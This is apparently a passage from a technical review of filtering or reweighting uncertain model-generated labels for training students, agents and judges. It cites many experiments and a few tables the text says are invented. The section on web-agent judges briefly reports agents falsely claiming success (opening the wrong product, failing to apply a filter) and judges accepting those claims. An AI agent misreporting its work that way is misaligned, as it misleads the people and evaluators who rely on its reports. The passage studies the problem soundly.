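The benchmarks' official rules made the opposite mistake, rejecting attempts that had succeeded. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it rejects a full sentence that names the same park. The table shows how many attempts each method would approve for every 100 real successes, based on its reported precision and recall.

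| Verdict from | Real successes approved | Failures approved | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official rules | 56 | 11 | 84% |
| Most precise model judge (GPT-4o) | 83 | 36 | 70% |

A developer with many attempts would probably do better with the rules, even though they discard almost half of the successes. If there are few attempts, or the websites have no such rules, the model judge may be the only practical choice.

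Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a judge approves 80% of successes and 20% of failures, its precision is 80% when the agent succeeds half the time, but only 50% when the agent succeeds one time in five. So we can't conclude from the figures of 70% and 87% that one judge is better than the other. The 70% may also be too low for the data that Lù and Reddy used, since their agent seems to have succeeded on most of its tasks.

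Some of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's own account. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted that too. A confidence threshold may not catch such errors, because a false account can raise the judge's confidence.

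### Which judges train better agents?

Judges have improved since then, at least for tasks on phones. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts at tasks in Android apps and had people label each one. They tested six judging methods with five models. The best combination, a simple prompt that gave Gemini 3 Flash up to 48 screenshots, agreed with the human labels 90.9% of the time.

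The models made different kinds of mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such attempts, 30 of which were successes judged as failures. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and 71 were failures judged as successes. The two models shared only 17 of these false successes, so requiring approval from both could remove many of Qwen's false successes.

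The number of judging methods that vote for an attempt can also serve as a confidence score. With GPT-5-mini, approving an attempt when at least three of the six methods voted for it gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%. The collection has 492 real successes, so the stricter rule removes about 34 false successes and loses about 127 real ones. For the same pool of attempts, the stricter rule is better only if a false success does nearly four times as much harm as a missed one.

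Finally, Wang and colleagues tested which judges are best for training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on the easy tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark with built-in checks, and changed only the source of the reward. Three of the agents got their rewards from judges that used the simple prompt, each with a different model.

| Reward from | Agent's best success rate | Judge's accuracy | Judge's recall | Judge's precision |
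| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in checks | 54.6% | 94.6% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 92.2% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.6% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 80.2% |

Agents trained with more accurate judges succeeded more often. Ranking the judges by precision alone would have put GPT-5.2 ahead of GPT-5-mini. Between the two judges with equal accuracy, the one with higher precision produced the better agent, which fits the idea that false successes do more harm than false failures. But the gap was only 2.7 points, and it disappeared on the full set of tasks when the researchers compared the agents at the end of training instead of at their best. The built-in checks also had an advantage because they decided the final scores.

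The way these agents learn may explain why precision was not enough. When a developer filters recordings for behavioural cloning, a success that the judge misses is left out of the training data, but in GRPO it stays in the group with a reward of 0. If the judge approves any other attempt in that group, the missed success gets a negative advantage, and training makes the correct actions less likely. GPT-5.2 missed about a quarter of the real successes, so its labels would often have led training to penalise the agent for doing the task correctly.

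## When does training on every label do as well or better?

Training on every label does as well or better when few labels are wrong, when the errors average out, when the confidence score does not identify the wrong labels, or when filtering removes examples the student needs. One of the largest losses from filtering is in *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), where a student trained on all of a model's solutions to programming problems scored 54.1% and one trained on only the correct solutions scored 47.0%. Longer training and larger students also make filtering less useful, at least when the discarded material is irrelevant rather than false.

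### Almost no errors to remove

Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, discarded 16% of their labels and saw almost no change. Their detector learns to recognise kinds of images that a classifier has never seen. To find training examples, the system labels each image in a mixed collection with the classifier's own guess, then looks for images whose labels would push the classifier's parameters in an unusual direction. In the filtering test, they first dropped every guess with a confidence below 0.6. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector accepted 0.01% of unfamiliar ones with or without the filter.

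Abbas and colleagues conclude that their method is resilient to low-confidence labels, but they tested this on only one easy pair of image collections. The error rate there was 0.01%, which left almost no room for a filter to improve it, so the result mainly shows that the task was easy. A test on a harder pair, where the unfiltered detector accepted 16% of the unfamiliar images, would have been more informative.

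Speech recognition is a better test because the students still made many mistakes. *StreamHear* (2026) ranked machine transcripts by the labeller's average log-probability and trained students on different shares of them. The table shows the percentage of words each student got wrong on two sets of recorded earnings calls.

| Transcripts kept | Earnings-21 | Earnings-22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 25% | 6.92% | 11.99% |
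| Top 50% | 6.83% | 11.86% |
| Top 75% | 6.72% | 11.80% |
| All | 6.63% | 11.76% |

Every increase in the retained fraction helped, although the total gain was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The paper's explanation is that the labeller had already adapted to this kind of speech, so even its less confident transcripts were usable. The form of the label probably matters too. Dropping a transcript with one wrong word in ten also discards nine correct words, whereas a wrong class label has no correct part to lose. Without random subsets of the same sizes, we can't tell whether the confident transcripts were better than average. If they were, the advantage didn't make up for having fewer of them.

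### Mistakes that average out

Some methods use labels only to compute an average, not to train a student, so a single wrong label has little influence. *CARPRT* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to classify images by matching them with texts such as "a photo of a cat". Accuracy depends on the wording, so the method combines 247 wordings and weights each one separately for every class. To set a wording's weight for "cat", it averages the match scores of all the images that CLIP labels "cat" under that wording.

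They then tried leaving out labels with a low match score, on six datasets:

| Minimum score | Labels kept | Average accuracy | Satellite images | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 66.4% | 55.6% | 48.9% |
| 0.25 | 77–98% | 66.3% | 54.9% | 47.5% |
| 0.30 | 15–60% | 66.5% | 58.3% | 47.5% |

The average hardly changed. On satellite images, the strict threshold raised the score by 2.8 points and the looser one lowered it by 0.7, so a developer with no checked labels could not have known which to use. Filtering by entropy gave averages of 65.8% and 66.4%.

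Averaging may explain these small effects. At the strict threshold, the filter discarded 85% of the texture labels, yet accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, which suggests that an average over a small part of the images is close to the average over all of them. But we don't know how many of the discarded labels were wrong, so the match score may also have been poor at finding errors.

### Uncertainty in the wrong places

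Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, ran a test that should have favoured filtering. They trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on labels from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They ranked the labels by entropy and replaced the most uncertain 5% or 25% with human labels instead of dropping them. This keeps all the data and should make the labels more accurate if the human labels are right.

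Their second way to find doubtful labels was to ask the labeller about each text several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. If the answer changed, they replaced the label with a human one. The table shows the students' accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

| Training labels | Film reviews | Product types | Political positions | Abusive tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
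| All from the language model | 93.0% | 92.7% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| High-entropy labels replaced | 93.3% | 91.8% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Changeable labels replaced | 93.5% | 95.1% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| All from people | 93.8% | 96.3% | 83.6% | 91.1% |

Replacing the high-entropy labels lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets, but the declines were small compared with the variation between runs, so the replacement probably made no difference to accuracy. It may have helped with rare classes. On the tweets, an F1 score that weights every class equally rose from 56.5 to 61.4, but this could also be chance.

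If replacing uncertain labels with correct ones does not help, most of the harmful errors must be among the labels the model was sure of. Replacing the labels that changed between the model's answers recovered 57% to 84% of the gap to human labels, so it was possible to find the errors. Part of this method's advantage over replacing uncertain labels may come from replacing more labels, and it also needs several answers per text. On film reviews, the gap was less than one point, so no filter could have helped much.

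The paper's introduction, however, reports that both methods had a recovery of 60–75% and that neither made training more stable. The results tables support the 60–75% figure only for the changeable labels. They also contradict the claim about stability on three datasets, where replacing those labels made repeated training runs agree with one another about as often as runs on human labels did.

A confidence score can also fail because it comes from the same source as the label. In *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026), a model trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, labeled another kind, such as clip art. A filter ranked the images by their similarity to a typical example of each class. It kept 70% of them at first and increased that share to 90% over the first thirty passes through the data. The average score on five tasks was 55.7 out of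 100 with the filter and 56.2 without it.

Filtering helped on only one task, the one where the original model had transferred worst and presumably made the most errors. Each result comes from a single run, and repeated runs typically differ by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so only the largest change, a loss of 1.85 points on aerial photographs, is clearly more than chance. The paper attributes part of the problem to the model's internal representation of the images, which influences both the labels and the similarity scores. Where the images already form tight groups in that representation, the score and label agree mostly because of this shared influence, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct.

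### Correct programs for easier problems

Even a nearly perfect filter can do harm. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to contest programming problems. The researchers ran each program against the problem's tests, which reveal errors much more reliably than a confidence score. They trained a 14-billion-parameter student model on different selections of these solutions and measured its success on two benchmarks.

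| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

On LiveCodeBench, the student trained only on failed programs scored more than 5 points higher than the one trained only on working programs. The researchers found that the failed programs came from harder problems. Keeping only working programs lowered the score by 7 points, and the smaller amount of data cannot explain most of that loss, because the set of failed programs was just as small and training on it lowered the score by less than 2 points. Filtering hurt mainly because it left easier problems, as in weak-to-strong training, where strict cuts removed the hard questions. On CodeContests, the differences were much smaller, and correct and incorrect solutions were about equally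 useful.

A failed program may also be mostly sound, with one bug at the end. But failures can still hurt training on some tasks. Lù and Reddy's web agent got worse when they added failed attempts to its training data.

Whether a filter helps can depend on how the developer measures success. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) trains a model on solutions it generated itself, so that it learns to write a series of different solutions to the same programming problem. Removing the training solutions that failed their tests improved the model's first attempt on all three benchmarks. But the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts changed little, and the only improvement too large to attribute to chance was on DS-1000. The filter had removed the most there, leaving 689 of 2,500 solutions, while it had kept about two thirds on the other two benchmarks. A developer who needs one good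 answer therefore has more reason to filter than one who can generate twenty programs and test them all.

### A method that keeps low-confidence examples

Cai, Li and Dong (2025), in *Low-Confidence Gold*, reversed ordinary confidence filtering by keeping only the low-confidence examples, and got a better student model. But their confidence score does not estimate whether a label is right.

Researchers started with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI language model. They grouped the instructions by topic and trained a small classifier, for only three passes, to predict the topic group from typical examples of each. They then applied it to the remaining instructions and kept about 6,000 on which its confidence was below 0.7. Low confidence means that an instruction doesn't fit neatly into one topic group, whether or not its Alpaca answer is correct.

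The table shows Mistral 7B's scores on the MT-Bench benchmark after training on each set. Another language model rated the answers out of 10.

| Training examples | Number | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 52,000 | 4.02 |
| Random | 6,000 | 4.31 |
| Low topic confidence | 6,000 | 4.89–5.09 |

The range in the last row covers two types of classifier. Training on 6,000 random examples worked better than training on all 52,000, so about 0.3 points of the gain came from using less of this data and the other 0.6 to 0.8 came from the choice of examples. The ranking was the same with Llama 3 8B. Unusual instructions seem to be more useful than typical ones, which fits the finding that an easy training set limits how much a student model improves. The experiment is not evidence for keeping labels that are probably wrong.

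### Keeping every label but trusting some less

Rahman and Caragea's method, LG-CoTrain, also discards nothing, but it reduces the influence of labels that look wrong. It needs a small number of human labels and works as follows:

1. A language model labels all the remaining texts.
2. Two classifiers train on separate halves of the human labels. After each pass, the method records the probability that each classifier gives to the language model's label for every text.
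3. For each label and each classifier, it computes the average c of these probabilities and their standard deviation v.
4. Two fresh classifiers train on all the language model's labels. One multiplies its loss on each label by c + v and the other by c − v, and each takes its weights from the other's record. The weights change after every pass.
5. Both classifiers train briefly on the human labels, and their average gives the final answer.

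If c is 0.9 and v is 0.05, the label gets a weight of 0.95 for one classifier and 0.85 for the other. If c is only 0.1, the weights are 0.15 and 0.05, so the label still counts a little. An ambiguous label with c = 0.5 and v = 0.4 gets weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The different weights keep the two classifiers different, so they are less likely to learn the same mistakes.

Rahman and Caragea compared this with other ways to use the same labels from Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter language model. The table gives average error rates for RoBERTa students on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Yahoo questions.

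| Method | Treatment of doubtful labels | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | Same weight as the others | 37.2% |
| VerifyMatch | Blended with human-labelled examples | 36.6% |
| Co-teaching | Dropped during training | 35.7% |
| LG-CoTrain | Reduced weight | 33.0% |
| *LG-CoTrain with only human labels* | – | 29.8% |

Co-teaching filters labels by training two networks side by side, with each passing the other only the examples it fits well. It beat ordinary training on every label by 1.5 points, but LG-CoTrain, which keeps and weights every label, beat co-teaching by another 2.7 points. On these datasets, then, keeping every label worked better than filtering only when the labels were suitably weighted.

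The comparison between weighting and dropping is not quite fair, because LG-CoTrain used human labels to set its first weights and to finish training, while Co-teaching apparently used none. Co-teaching's result is the same however many human labels were available. Some of the 2.7-point difference may come from LG-CoTrain's use of these labels.

Rahman and Caragea also report a large lead over FixMatch, the threshold method from 2020. Much of that lead comes from a better labeller, so it is not evidence against thresholds. Across five datasets, the average error was 23.3% for LG-CoTrain and 29.8% for FixMatch. FixMatch trained on its own predictions, while Phi-3's direct answers already had an average error of only 25.0%.

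### Does more compute favour keeping everything?

Much of the research on this question concerns web data for pretraining, which developers filter by quality, not by a labeller's confidence. In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on a pool of 128 million captioned images. A common filter kept only the pairs whose image and caption matched well according to an existing CLIP model, about 10% of the pool. This closely resembles confidence filtering, since the caption acts as a label and the match score estimates whether it is right.

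With enough compute to process 128 million pairs, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered pool did better. By then the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times, but each pair in the full pool only three or four times. Each repetition teaches less than the one before. Goyal and colleagues describe this with a half-life τ, so that a pair's utility parameter after k repetitions is

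b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where b is its value for a new pair. Good pairs start with a higher utility but lose it as they repeat, until a worse pair that the model has seen less often is more useful. The best cut therefore depended on the length of training. With a budget of 32 million pairs, keeping the best 10–20% worked best, while with 640 million, the best 40% did better.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that language models can do best with no filter. They applied five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text, to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and tested how well each predicted text from three cleaner collections.

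With the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered sets continued to give better results than the unfiltered one. With models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered set gave better results than all five after enough training. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, but lack of text does not fully explain why it failed. When Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens from that filter, the unfiltered set still did better.

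With more data, filtering stayed ahead for longer. For a model with a billion parameters, training on all the text beat training on the 13% kept by the RefinedWeb filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes with 2 billion tokens, and ten with 10 billion. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training without filtering would do better at around 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs at the time. For now, filtering still makes sense for pretraining on the whole web.

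### Junk text and false answers

Large models can tolerate a lot of low-quality training data. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order, up to eight times as much as the normal text. The smallest model got worse. After long training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where it was still improving when training ended. A scrambled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a large enough model can learn something from it.

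They do not expect the same tolerance for false statements. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will probably learn the wrong capital. To see how common such errors are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Of the pages that supported or contradicted the correct answer, at most 8% contradicted it.

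In the terms used for the Playhouse labels, web text contains much that is irrelevant but little that is wrong. Labels from a pretrained model can be mostly relevant but often wrong, especially if the labeller has to choose from a fixed list. Large models' tolerance of noisy web text is therefore a good reason not to worry about irrelevant labels like "a cube", but it is little evidence that they tolerate wrong labels, such as "a car" for a plane.

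Mohri and colleagues also give a simple model of when a filter helps. It assumes that a large, well-trained student answers a question by a vote among similar training examples. Let p be the share of those examples with the correct label, c the share of the correct ones that the filter keeps, and w the share of the wrong ones that it keeps. The fall in the student's loss on that question is

−ln( p + (1 − p) × w/c )

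This is positive when w is smaller than c, that is, when the filter keeps correct labels more often than wrong ones. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones. If 80% of the similar examples were correct, filtering raises the student's probability of giving the right answer from 80% to 92%. If 98% were correct, filtering raises it only from 98% to 99.3%.

The same filter can help on one question and hurt on another. On a hard question, the labeller may be less confident in its correct labels than in its wrong ones. If the filter keeps 5% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones, the student's probability of answering correctly falls from 80% to 67%. The formula depends only on proportions, so it leaves out the effect of having fewer examples, which the break-even rule includes.

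The effect of repetition should carry over to model-generated labels more directly, because it does not depend on what is wrong with the discarded data. But it matters only if training is long. Goyal and colleagues saw the filter's advantage disappear at 30 or more passes over the data, and a student model that makes three passes over its labels is far from that. A developer who keeps a tenth of the labels and makes ten times as many passes to use the same compute could reach 30.

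## How should the cut be chosen, and what can be done with the uncertain labels?

The most reliable way to choose a cut is to train student models with different fractions of the data kept, including 100%, and compare them on examples that people have labelled. Checking a few hundred labels can narrow down which fractions to try. Training another student on a random subset the same size as the filtered set shows whether the confidence score helped. Instead of dropping uncertain examples, the developer can give their labels less weight or get new labels from a better model or from people.

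### From a checked sample to a few candidate cuts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels for a two-class task. The developer sorts them by confidence, splits them into fifths, and has people label 50 random examples from each fifth without seeing the model's answers. The accuracies below are invented. The last column estimates how many correct labels each set is worth, using the break-even rule for random noise.

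| Labels kept | Accuracy of the last fifth added | Accuracy of all kept labels | Equivalent correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 96% | 96% | 1,700 |
| 4,000 | 92% | 94% | 3,100 |
| 6,000 | 84% | 90.7% | 4,000 |
| 8,000 | 70% | 85.5% | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 48% | 78% | 3,100 |

The cleanest set is worth the least because it is so small. Labels in the least confident fifth are no more accurate than a coin toss, so dropping them should help. It is unclear whether dropping the next fifth would help, especially as its accuracy, estimated from 50 checks, has a standard error of about 6 points. The developer would therefore train student models on 60%, 80% and 100% of the labels. They might also train one on 40%, because the rule undervalues filtering if the errors are systematic.

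The validation examples need labels from people, because scoring against the labeller's own labels would reward a student for copying the labeller's mistakes. They should also include enough hard and rare examples to score these separately. With 500 validation examples and an accuracy near 80%, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so small differences between cuts are weak evidence that one is better. The winning score is likely to be a little too high, so the developer needs a separate test set to measure the final result.

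The unfiltered student should get as much tuning as the filtered ones. Shu and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for security classifiers, including a confidence threshold that the search could effectively switch off. The best combination beat the strongest default method on all five datasets, by 0.7 to 12.7 points out of 100. But tuning only the classifier, with the same 100 tries, recovered a median of 86% of that gain. Removing the confidence filter from the search changed the scores by at most 0.3 points. If they had compared the tuned system only with untuned ones, they could easily have credited the filter with gains from tuning the classifier.

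### Cleaner labels, or just different examples?

A filter changes the number of labels, their accuracy and the mix of examples at once. Training on a few comparison sets can separate these effects. The success rates here are invented.

| Training set | Success |
| --- | --- |
| All 10,000 labels | 70% |
| Most confident 5,000 | 74% |
| Random 5,000 | 66% |
| Most confident 5,000, with errors corrected | 76% |
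| Random 5,000, with errors corrected | 80% |

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident half against all labels | +4 | Whether the filter is worth using |
| Random half against all labels | −4 | The cost of having less data |
| Confident half against random half | +8 | The benefit of choosing by confidence |
| Corrected confident half against confident half | +2 | The harm from errors the filter missed |
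| Corrected confident half against corrected random half | −4 | The cost of a less useful mix of examples |

In this example the filter is worth using, but a stricter cut probably wouldn't help much, because the remaining errors reduce performance by only 2 points. The developer could gain more by getting correct labels for the discarded examples. If training on the confident half had worked only as well as training on the random half, the confidence score would have added nothing, even if both beat training on the full set.

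Correcting 5,000 labels by hand is expensive, but the developer can run the corrected versions on smaller sets or on a similar dataset with known answers. A student trained on half the data for the same number of passes gets half as many updates, so it also helps to compare students after equal numbers of training steps.

Whether filtering helps can depend on the student model. In the chess experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 36.9% of puzzles after training on the labels with the highest plain confidence and 27.0% after training on the same number of random ones. A 14-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with the confident labels than with the random ones (37.5% against 38.1%). Developers should therefore run the controls on the model they will use.

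### A separate cut for each class

A single confidence cut for all classes can remove most of a difficult class. Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs "plane", mostly with confidence above 0.9, and another 1,000 "pear", mostly with confidence between 0.6 and 0.8. Keeping the most confident half of the 2,000 labels retains nearly all the planes and hardly any pears, even if the pear labels are just as accurate.

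*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) found a similar problem with photographs of clouds. A confidence threshold of 0.95 kept labels that were 94.6% to 97.7% accurate, but mostly for easy, distinctive skies rather than mixed clouds. Adding these labels to the training data did not consistently improve the score that weights every class equally.

The simplest remedy is to rank the labels within each class by confidence and keep the top fraction of each. *DialogGraph-LLM* (2025) does this when labelling the intent behind recorded conversations, so that common intents do not crowd out rare ones. Keeping the same fraction of every class preserves the mix of labels, but it also keeps bad labels from any class the labeller usually gets wrong.

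If some labels have been checked, the developer can instead set each class's threshold according to how accurate that class's labels are. *ThreshGuide* (2026), a method for outlining organs in medical scans, sets each threshold to balance correctness against the amount of usable data, and gives more weight to correctness in classes with many errors.

Another approach compares how often each class appears in the model's labels with how often it appears in a small set labelled by people. If "pear" makes up 10% of the human labels but only 4% of the model's, the method lowers the threshold for "pear". *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) combines this comparison with a measure of how poorly the student has learned each class, again for outlining objects in images. Recall on the rare classes was about 76–77% with either signal alone and 86.4% with both. Precision also rose, to 84.0%, so the lower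 thresholds did not simply let in more errors.

All these methods group examples by the label the model gave them, since the true class is unknown. If the model labels every pear "light bulb", no threshold for "pear" can recover them.

### A threshold that limits the noise rate

A developer may want to know that at most 10% of the kept labels are wrong. The share of errors in a checked sample is not enough, because the sample may be lucky. Uzunoğlu and colleagues add a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. They accept a threshold if

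measured noise + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) ≤ target

where n is the number of checked labels that pass the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the true noise rate is higher than the left-hand side. They then use the loosest threshold that meets this condition.

With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.0/1,000), or about 5.5 percentage points. For a target of 10%, the measured noise can be at most about 4.5%, which allows 22 wrong labels out of 500. Only labels above the threshold count towards n. If the threshold keeps a sixth of the labels, the developer has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen labels to find 500 that pass.

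Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the rule on chess puzzles, with 3,000 checked labels, a target noise rate of 10% and δ = 0.1. It selected a threshold of 0.895 on their learned score, which kept only 16.1% of the labels, and the noise rate among them was below the target. The rule limits only noise, so a looser cut that keeps more labels could still produce a better student.

The formula is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries many thresholds and picks one that passes is more likely to pick one that passed by luck. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. The chess test had 3,000 candidate thresholds, one for each checked label, so δ fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. This raises the margin at the selected threshold from 4.9 points to 10.4, which is more than the target itself. With the correction, the lowest bound at any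 threshold was about 15.1%, so none passed. The reported result uses the uncorrected formula.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest trying fewer thresholds, such as 100, or choosing the threshold on one part of the checked labels and testing it on the rest. In their example, 100 candidates would still have been too many, because the lowest possible bound would have stayed above 12%. Much of the difficulty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for more random variation than labels with a low error rate have. An exact binomial bound is tighter. In the example with 500 labels, it accepts up to 38 errors instead of 22. With 100 candidates, it would also have accepted a threshold close to the one for the chess puzzles.

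### When the labels come in groups

Both bounds assume that the checked labels are independent, which is rarely true for agents. If a booking website is hard to use, many attempts at the same booking will fail together. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much agent evaluation a model can take over while keeping its error rate within a set limit. In one collection of simple web tasks, 512 attempts at 32 tasks carried about as much information as 39 independent attempts.

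An exact binomial bound that ignored this grouping allowed automatic verdicts on 98% of the attempts in that collection, with a 20% limit on the error rate. When Gan and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the resamples, although the bound was supposed to keep this to 5%. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to task averages avoids the problem, but it allowed no automatic verdicts in any of their seven collections.

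They instead use a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw as many tasks as there are in the checked data, allowing repeats, and include every attempt at each one.
2. Compute the judge's error rate among the attempts that a threshold would decide automatically.
3. Repeat this many times, and accept the threshold if nearly all the error rates are within the budget. With 40 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.05, "nearly all" means all but about one in 800.
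4. Use the accepted threshold that decides the most attempts.

With an error budget of 10%, this method accepted the verdicts of a small, specially trained judge on 30% of attempts at tool-use tasks and 59% of attempts on live websites. The method is approximate, but in simulations with as few as 20 tasks it exceeded its error budget in at most 1% of trials. The evidence against the simpler bound is weaker, because it failed on only one real collection and in none of the simulations.

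The judge could reliably identify many failed attempts, but its approvals rarely met the budget, so nearly all the accepted verdicts were rejections. The rejections can save human reviewers a lot of time, but a developer who wants to train an agent on successful attempts needs reliable approvals.

Gan and colleagues also used the approved rejections as new training labels for the judge. In each of six rounds, between 0% and 4.1% of the new labels were wrong. One round on the tool-use tasks raised the share of attempts the judge could decide from 29% to 34%. On the live websites, a second round lowered that share from 59% to 47%, although only 2.4% of its new labels were wrong. The researchers attribute the drop to the narrow selection of examples, all of them failures, which limiting the share of wrong labels does not prevent.

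### Giving doubtful labels less weight

The developer can reduce a doubtful label's influence instead of dropping it. LG-CoTrain does this for text classifiers, and half-credit for "unsure" verdicts does it for robots. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does it for preference labels. It estimates the probability w that each label is correct from the annotator's reliability η and the probability p that the student gives to the labelled preference.

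w = pη / ( pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) )

The student then trains towards the labelled preference with weight w and towards the opposite preference with weight 1 − w. After each batch, the method moves η towards the average w of that annotator's labels.

The table shows the effect for an annotator who is right 90% of the time. The last two columns give the strength of the training signal towards the label, where 1 is the maximum.

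| Student's p | Estimated w | Signal in ordinary DPO | Signal with RE-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

Ordinary DPO learns most from the labels to which the student assigns the lowest probability, while RE-PO learns almost nothing from them. In RE-PO's formulas, the training signal is w − p, which is always positive for an annotator who is right more than half the time. A low w therefore weakens the signal without reversing it, although Cao and colleagues write that it reverses the direction of training.

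RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral 7B as the student, and from 40.8% to 44.1% with Llama 3 8B. The Mistral gain depends heavily on the starting value of η, which was 0.9. Three other starting values gave win rates of only 30.9% to 31.4%. Cao and colleagues also tried *label smoothing*, which treats every label as having the same small chance of being wrong. RE-PO did better than label smoothing in six of eight combinations of student and training method.

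These tests treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. On MultiPref, where each of 227 annotators had a separate η, RE-PO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% with Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% with Mistral. The main comparisons do not include a student trained without the low-weight labels, so they do not show that weighting beats filtering.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison, using a method built on SimPO, a variant of DPO that trains the student to prefer the labelled answer by at least a fixed margin. The method lowers the margin for pairs where the student's reward gap is small and raises it where the gap is large, which works like smoothing the ambiguous labels more than the clear ones. The table gives the average of three win rates for Mistral 7B, with and without randomly flipped labels.

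| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 26.9% | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Same smoothing for every label | 27.1% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| Method that also drops ambiguous pairs | 27.7% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| Dynamic margins | 29.0% | 26.3% | 24.7% |

Dynamic margins scored highest each time, but with flipped labels their lead over the method that drops pairs was less than a point, which could be chance. Their lead over SimPO was also no larger with flipped labels than without, so it may have little to do with handling wrong labels. A lower margin hardly weakens the signal from a label strongly contradicted by the student's gap. If the gap is 3 in the opposite direction from the label, lowering the margin from 1 to 0.5 reduces the signal only from 0.98 to 0.97.

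### Asking a better labeller

Developers can also relabel the uncertain examples. Shi and colleagues used the newly trained student for this, but a larger model may be a better choice if the developer can afford it. In the invented sample at the start of this section, the bottom fifth of the labels was 48% accurate. If a larger model relabels those 2,000 examples with 85% accuracy, overall accuracy rises from 78% to 85.4%. Dropping them gives almost the same accuracy, 85.5%, but leaves only 8,000 examples and removes many of the hard ones. If the larger model costs 20 times as much per label, the original labels plus the relabeled fifth cost a quarter as much as labeling every example with the larger model.

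*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) adds a guarantee to this kind of division of labour. A model labels the examples below an uncertainty threshold and experts label the rest. The method uses a small sample of expert labels to set the threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate of the whole dataset stays below a target. The expert labels count as correct, so the error rate among the model's labels can be higher than the target. If the model labels 60% of the examples with an error rate of 8%, the overall error rate is 4.8%. The method can also account for price differences between models.

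New labels help only if the uncertainty score finds the errors, which entropy did not do in Lu and Smith's experiment.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

People can check only a small share of the labels, and if they check only the uncertain ones, they will miss the model's confident mistakes. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) therefore give every text some chance of a human check, with a higher chance where they expect larger errors. They ask the language model for its confidence and use the human labels collected so far to learn how confidence relates to error.

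Their goal is to estimate a quantity, such as the share of news articles that lean left, and not to train a student. For a simple average, and with full use of the model's labels, each text contributes

model's label + (human label − model's label) / π

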